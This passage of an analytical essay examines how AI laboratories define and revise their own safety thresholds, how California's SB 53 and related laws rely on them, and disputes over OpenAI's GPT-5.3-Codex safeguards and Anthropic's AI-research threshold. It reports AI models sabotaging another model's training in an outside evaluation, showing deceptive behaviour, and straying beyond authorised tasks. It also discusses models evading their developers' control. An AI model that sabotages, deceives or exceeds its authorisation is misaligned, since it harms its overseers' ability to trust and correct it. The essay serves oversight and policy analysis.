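| Evidence | A reasoned judgement, with no fixed test | Tests with preset scores, deep dives and judgement | Early-warning tests and a broader risk assessment |
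| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who may change the text | The board, on a proposal from the same two executives | OpenAI, with the Safety Advisory Group recommending changes | Google DeepMind |
| What follows | Security and monitoring work, and outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | A documented safety case before broad deployment |

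Anthropic's "double the rate" means fitting two years of progress into one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would therefore bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

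Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling.

OpenAI's Critical level requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, so that an advance like that from its o1 model to o3 takes about four weeks. Using Anthropic's figure of a ninefold gain per year, five years of progress in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would be well over its threshold, while OpenAI could still be at High unless it also judged that it had a superhuman researcher.

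Anthropic's threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had stated in its document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Unlike an SAE level, which always applies to a particular feature of a car, this threshold can apply to a whole company's pace of work.

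OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is simpler and stricter than what Anthropic now promises. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security projects, and have at least one disinterested outsider review its Risk Reports. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including controls that would stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model, but it can't commit to following them alone.

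Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, but it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

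At both companies, executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before it broadly deploys a model, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

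### How the autonomy thresholds changed

Each of the three laboratories began with a threshold or category for autonomy in general. Within about eighteen months, each had moved, split or dropped it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Crossing it would have triggered the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more tests and faster preparation. In the changelog of its current policy, Anthropic explains that it set the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the level it first chose, did not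 need the stronger safeguards.

The same revision added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split that threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It wanted to make clear which abilities would need more than its existing safeguards.

The entry-level threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The current text has a single, high threshold for AI research and the new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

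Anthropic then revised the surviving threshold twice in five months. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress.

In July, version 3.4 addressed a hypothetical case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools made up the difference. The tools would be doubling the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but progress would only continue at its previous pace. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may continue as before and the threshold is meant to catch the start of progress that feeds on itself. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

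In April 2025, OpenAI divided the Model Autonomy category of its first framework into three. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with High and Critical levels. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not given levels. OpenAI explained that self-improvement poses a distinct risk of rapid, hard-to-track acceleration and needs its own tests, and that it had not yet worked out well enough how the other two could cause severe harm.

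A model that could copy itself and resist shutdown would therefore not reach High for that ability alone. OpenAI lists making replication a Tracked Category as a possible response. Long-range Autonomy already has some effect, since a model rated High in any Tracked Category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in how it ran the programme. The changelog is incomplete, thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, so readers who want to trace every change have to compare the versions themselves.

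The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had separate domains for autonomy and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025, the company reorganised its levels around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which an AI system hides aims that conflict with its makers' (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). It used levels of "instrumental reasoning" for deceptive alignment, an approach it later called exploratory.

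The September 2025 version gave more attention to machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments because these can be dangerous too. Version 3.1 then merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain and added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains to help the company spot and evaluate risks that its critical levels don't cover.

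All three companies thus shifted from asking whether a model can act alone to asking whether it can speed up AI research. A likely reason is that acting alone became an ordinary selling point. Anthropic's early autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and by early 2026 METR had estimated a longer time horizon than that for Claude Opus 4.6. A laboratory can't decide when to be more careful by using a threshold that every good coding agent crosses. The change makes sense for a company worried about catastrophe, but the frameworks now offer very little to a customer who wants to know how independently an agent will act.

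### The case for laboratory authorship

Laboratories have powerful models months before anyone else can use them, so their staff are usually the first to see a new ability. They also wrote thresholds down early. OpenAI notes that it published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the capabilities the framework describes, as a guide to recognising them and planning a response. Several SC 42 projects have taken three years, and one that started in December 2023 and took that long would be publishing its standard now.

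Early thresholds are also likely to be wrong, which favours an author who can correct them quickly. The replication threshold is one example from Anthropic's changelog. The company also changed the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of good ones. It dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, because new research can make such specific methods outdated. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and many standards committees would not have reached a first ballot in that time.

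The laboratories write their documents separately but learn from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. As a result, the laboratories' twelve documents may become more alike than the dozen scales for agents, which were mostly written from scratch.

Laboratories learn what their models can do before outsiders do. That is a good reason for them to help write thresholds, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision, because they can share their results with an outsider in confidence, as Anthropic has done with METR. The ability to change thresholds quickly lets a company correct mistakes, but it also lets the company remove thresholds it finds inconvenient.

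GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, the current policy, has no such general promise. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is serious, but it concerns competitors rather than anything Anthropic had learned about which abilities are dangerous.

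Self-checking also has a mixed record. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it reported several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it was complete. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

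Not all the laboratories defend the arrangement as permanent. Anthropic writes that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### What the law leaves to the company

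GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A code of practice spells out the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. All three laws leave companies to write their own thresholds.

| Rule | What the company defines | What the authorities can punish |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests and safeguards | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, at up to $1 million per violation |
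| RAISE Act | Much the same | Missing reports and false statements, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | Tiers for four named risks, and how much risk is acceptable | Breaches of the AI Act behind the code, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests models against them. It may change the framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

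The legislature did define the catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. These include a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The legal definition therefore includes autonomous action, but the company decides how much ability to act alone should count as a warning.

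SB 53 sets a far lower threshold than some laboratories set themselves. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or the stability of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also announced a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new framework's risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the European code names. Harmful manipulation is closely related to persuasion, which OpenAI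 had removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaching its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. J3016 never did this for carmakers. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A laboratory with two documents can put the minimum in the one it files under the law and keep its more ambitious promises in the other, where a breach may carry no fine.

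New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed to replace the ban with duties that are close to California's and start in January 2027. But companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

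The EU published its code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026, and it can also question whether a company's risk assessment is good enough. In California, a laboratory could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and the attorney general could do little as long as the laboratory published it honestly and followed it.

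## Do self-defined tiers allow strategic ambiguity?

SB 53 lets California fine an AI company for breaching its own safety framework, so whether the company has broken the law can depend on how an unclear sentence in that framework is interpreted. The company that wrote the sentence is usually also the first to interpret it. In February 2026, OpenAI defended releasing a new model by saying that one of its safety rules was ambiguous and that it had meant the more lenient reading.

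Strategic ambiguity is wording that an author deliberately leaves open to several readings to serve their own goals. Eric Eisenberg introduced the idea in a 1984 paper on organisational communication, which argued against the usual advice to be as clear as possible. People in organisations often have conflicting goals, and Eisenberg held that an unclear message can serve those goals better than a clear one. It can promote "unified diversity", in which people who disagree about the details still support the same text. It makes change easier, because an organisation can reinterpret an old text without replacing it. It also protects people who already have power or a good reputation, because readers who trust them will interpret unclear wording charitably.

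Eisenberg did not mean "strategic ambiguity" as an accusation. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe a line of research in which ambiguity about goals helps people with different aims work together. Ambiguity becomes a problem when one side has much more power to settle the meaning. Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, examined whether employees could speak freely about ambiguous messages from their managers. A safety framework has a similar imbalance, because outsiders can propose a reading but the company decides which one to act on.

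### Four tests

A company may write the same sentence because it is unsure or because it wants flexibility. Four questions help to distinguish these reasons.

1. Could the author have been more precise? A company can't define a limit that nobody knows how to measure.
2. Does the reading it chose favour the author?
3. Did the author choose that reading after learning the result?
4. Did the author disclose the choice, and when?

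Suppose the vendor of an online shop's coding agent promises that the agent will ask before making "significant" changes. The agent releases a one-line fix without asking, and the checkout page breaks. The vendor replies that one line isn't significant. The vendor could have written "before every release", its interpretation saves it from paying a refund, and it settled on that interpretation after the page broke. All three facts point towards strategic ambiguity. If the manual had already defined "significant" as more than ten lines when the shop bought the agent, the shop might still dislike the rule but would have known about it.

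The tests give evidence of intent but don't prove it. An honest company may not notice that a rule is unclear until a case comes up, and its staff may sincerely remember intending the reading that suits them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, a rating that calls for safeguards against misalignment under the company's framework. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its makers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

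OpenAI had already given its answer in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. In a note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity required the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

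This defence depends on two separate questions, and the first test gives a different result for each. One is when the safeguards apply. OpenAI could have settled that in April 2025 by adding to the framework the short phrase it put in the system card ten months later. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the original wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

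OpenAI had a better excuse on the other question, what counts as long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

The evidence in the system card is mixed enough that a fair assessor could probably have decided either way. OpenAI credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks, where it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios. The US government's testers at CAISI saw it find new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it failed two of the hardest scenarios, which involved evading defences and hijacking network traffic, and it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.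 The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also used opposite burdens of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, even though it had no definitive evidence. But it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, despite lacking a robust test that could rule it out. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the rule.

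Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told the model to sabotage another model's training. Its mean score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument for doing without the safeguards was largely an argument of this kind. Apollo also found low but non-zero rates of deceptive behaviour. However, the sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide sabotage in a real laboratory.

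On the second test, the lenient reading clearly favoured OpenAI. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the stricter reading required. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to strengthen its controls or hold the model back. The lenient reading exempted it from a heavier duty, much as the Level 2 label did for Tesla.

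The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its interpretation with the model's test results, on the day it needed that interpretation. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but the system card is the earliest public statement of it in the dispute. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI does better on disclosure, since it told readers itself about the ambiguity and the missing test. Without that note, the critics would have had less evidence for their argument. OpenAI also promised to make the rule more explicit in future versions of the framework, but ten months later, the April 2025 version still appears to be current. The same safeguard came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were questioning OpenAI's compliance after an incident with what the headline called "rogue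 models".

OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have settled the question. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. That principle would favour the Midas Project if a court applied it to a safety framework, but it is uncertain whether one would. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, found the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

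### How Anthropic stayed below its AI-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks less ambiguous because it includes a number, a doubling of the rate of progress. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it "knew future models would be close" to the AI-research threshold then in force, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), and it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for later models.

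In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring.

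The number in the threshold is of little use unless everyone agrees on what has to double. Anthropic settled on progress rather than researchers' productivity, and the two differ greatly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a way to estimate the difference, which works as follows for Anthropic's example of a normal year.

1. A year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain instead of the usual ninefold one.
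2. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.
3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of three takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she suspects the figure is now nearer ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. The model is very simple, but it suggests that Anthropic chose a reading several times harder to meet than doubled productivity. That choice favoured the company, but it also better fitted the original wording, which referred to "AI progress".

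### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with what METR found in a private version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a further estimate from September. Together with the later filings, these sources show how Anthropic's position changed over three months.

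| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, public version | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Brinsa |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Best estimate just below 2, but "plausible we do exceed this factor" | Brinsa |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast | Mowshowitz |
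| Early November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, based on expected progress | Zinner |

The two August versions are the best evidence of strategic ambiguity at Anthropic. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers would not have guessed that the company was so close to the threshold or thought it might already have crossed it. Anthropic did have a reason to err low, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

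Anthropic had already written more precise wording in the private version. The wording it published favoured the company, which knew its own estimate at the time of writing. Anthropic did disclose the fuller version to METR, which could tell the public about it in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

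The August report also covered changes to two of Anthropic's thresholds, one for AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, according to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the weapons threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. The new wording is somewhat clearer and Anthropic disclosed the change, so this is better described as raising the threshold than as leaving it vague, but the result is much the same for anyone relying on the threshold as a warning.

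### What METR measured

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside estimate of the speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal results for released and unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

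The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

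Staff also reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's estimate of what a doubling would require. METR considered both the polls and the earlier survey very loose evidence.

The estimates varied so widely that Anthropic could honestly have reported that it was above the threshold, below it or unable to tell. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic can answer that its policy compares current progress with its best earlier sustained period. METR's baseline included a slower period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

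Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, and arguably a good reason for a company worried about a race. Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Released models are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at them could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

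### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's announcement of 10 November relied on expected progress, which its policy counts as well as observed progress. This is sensible in principle, because a warning is more useful before the danger arrives, but nobody outside the company can check when it began to expect something. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two in August, so it could arguably have announced the same expectation three months earlier. Relying on expected progress also let the company acknowledge the threshold without conceding that any model it was selling had reached it.

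The announcement is still evidence against a purely cynical view. Anthropic could have used the wide range of estimates to keep reporting "not yet", but it publicly stated that it had crossed its own line only five days after METR published its findings. Its motives may have been mixed. The statement appeared in a document for investors, who may welcome faster progress, and hiding an important fact from investors risks a lawsuit. Anthropic also knew that METR had seen its private figures, which may have influenced the decision.

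### How much the text requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to interpret unclear terms, but a framework can also be clear and require very little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which concerns what a thing makes possible or difficult for its users, to sort the framework's statements by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They also compared the risks in the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of the dangers people have attributed to AI.

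The paper finds that OpenAI's framework requests evaluations for only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue, encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. This last finding explains the paper's title, since the framework can't guarantee anything if the chief executive may override it.

The first result is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI meant the framework for severe harms and has other policies for everyday ones. "Guarantee" is also a demanding standard, since many useful company policies leave the final decision to an executive. The method shows what OpenAI could do without breaching its framework, not what it actually does. But what the framework allows is the relevant question under SB 53, because the Attorney General can hardly fine the company for breaching its framework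 if the text allows what it did.

### Reasons for leaving terms open

Some of the vagueness comes from the difficulty of measuring what models can do. Kinniment and colleagues argue that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests have become too easy and no longer register improvements. A threshold defined by a score on one of those tests would be precise, but the score would no longer show whether a new model was more dangerous than the last.

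A precise rule is also easier to game. If OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as a particular TerminalBench score, it could release a model that scored one point lower, or try less hard to get the model's best score. A broader term lets the company's experts respond to a danger that the test missed, but it also lets them dismiss a danger that the test found.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suggest a reasonable compromise between fixed thresholds and expert judgment. The company set a threshold for each of three tests, which covered finding weaknesses, attacking consistently and carrying out a whole attack. It said that passing all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, and OpenAI accepted the High rating even though it wasn't certain the model deserved it. The precise thresholds left the company less room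 to argue, while its experts could still consider evidence from outside the tests. OpenAI had nothing similar for long-range autonomy, where the dispute arose.

A company's own standards can also lead it to withhold a product. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

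Missing a planned release is expensive for a company competing closely with Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI's standards evidently influenced its decision. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour, not its capability tier. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model whose behaviour it dislikes, but it provides less evidence about whether the wording of its thresholds would force it to. Outsiders also can't tell how bad the results had to be before the company acted.

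Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. A company can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers keep using it, and that internal use is the main concern for a threshold about AI research.

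### Effects and motives

The effects of the unclear wording are fairly easy to establish. OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that one reading of its framework required, and ten months later outsiders still had no authoritative answer about which reading was right. Anthropic's public August report said the company was below its threshold, but readers didn't learn how much doubt there had been until November. There is no evidence that either episode caused a catastrophe, or that clearer wording would have changed either company's decision. OpenAI might have written the lenient rule from the start.

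Motive is much harder to establish from published documents. The relevant evidence would be drafts of OpenAI's 2025 framework, or messages showing whether anyone raised the stricter reading before its release. An investigation by the Attorney General might uncover them. Congress could also demand documents, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

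Even those documents might not reveal a plan. Eisenberg's "unified diversity" suggests that safety staff and product staff may have failed to agree on a rule and settled for a sentence both could accept. Nobody would have intended to mislead anyone, but the company could still have chosen how to read the sentence when the model was ready.

A pattern across many cases would be more informative than any single case. If the ambiguity were not strategic, companies should fairly often settle on readings that go against their interests. OpenAI's reading of the safeguards rule favoured the company, but its decision to treat the model as High for cybersecurity did not. Anthropic's August wording favoured Anthropic, and its November announcement is hard to classify. There are too few cases so far to reveal a pattern, and the public mostly hears about those that a company or a critic chose to publicise.

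## What would third-party definition change?

Outsiders disputed Tesla's label for City Streets and OpenAI's reading of its own safeguards rule, but no independent body ruled promptly on either dispute. A third party, independent of both the vendor and the customer, could write the scale, assign products to tiers, check the assignments or set the consequences of each tier. Other industries have given outsiders only some of these powers, and their experience suggests that the choice of powers matters a great deal.

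### An outside author

Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for germs that rarely make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for germs such as Ebola. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe the levels in a manual they first published in 1984. The manual is advisory. Each institution assesses its own work and chooses the level, usually with help from its biosafety committee.

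Because biosafety levels are defined by an outside body, no laboratory can redefine Level 3 to suit an experiment. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels, but it can rewrite its own. Having a biosafety manual did not mean the government knew what laboratories were doing, though. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that no federal agency knew how many Level 3 and Level 4 laboratories the country had.

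If a standards body defined the tiers for coding agents, as SAE does for driving automation, "deployment approval" would mean the same thing from every vendor, and an online shop could compare products. A vendor could still put its agent in the wrong tier.

### An outside assigner

Crash-test ratings go further, because the outsider also does the testing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, designs its own tests, buys the cars and publishes the results, favorable or not. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their designs. Four years later it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

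The carmakers had improved what the institute measured, so it added a passenger-side rating. Anyone who tests AI agents should expect vendors to respond the same way. If the tester always checks whether an agent asks before deploying code, vendors will make sure it does, but may pay less attention to whether it asks before deleting a database. The tester would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

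In March 2024, the institute also rated 14 supervised driving systems on how well they keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. It rated 11 "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, without needing to know what Tesla intended the systems to become.

Insurers pay for those tests, but bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. Moody's was charging issuers by 1971, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In a 2012 paper, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers, and the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

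An outside rater can therefore become more generous when the party it rates starts paying, even if it was independent before and keeps the same scale. A vendor that pays for its agent's rating would have a similar influence, especially if it could switch to another rater the next year.

### An outside checker

The US Federal Aviation Administration writes the safety rules for aircraft and can refuse to approve a design. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

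An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the approval in 2019 and found that the FAA knew too little about the software, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

Delegation can be reasonable. Flying became very safe while regulators relied on it, and Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than anyone in government. But the FAA also needed Boeing to tell it which features deserved attention. An outside evaluator at an AI laboratory has a similar problem, because it can't ask for a log or an internal model that it doesn't know about.

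### Outside consequences

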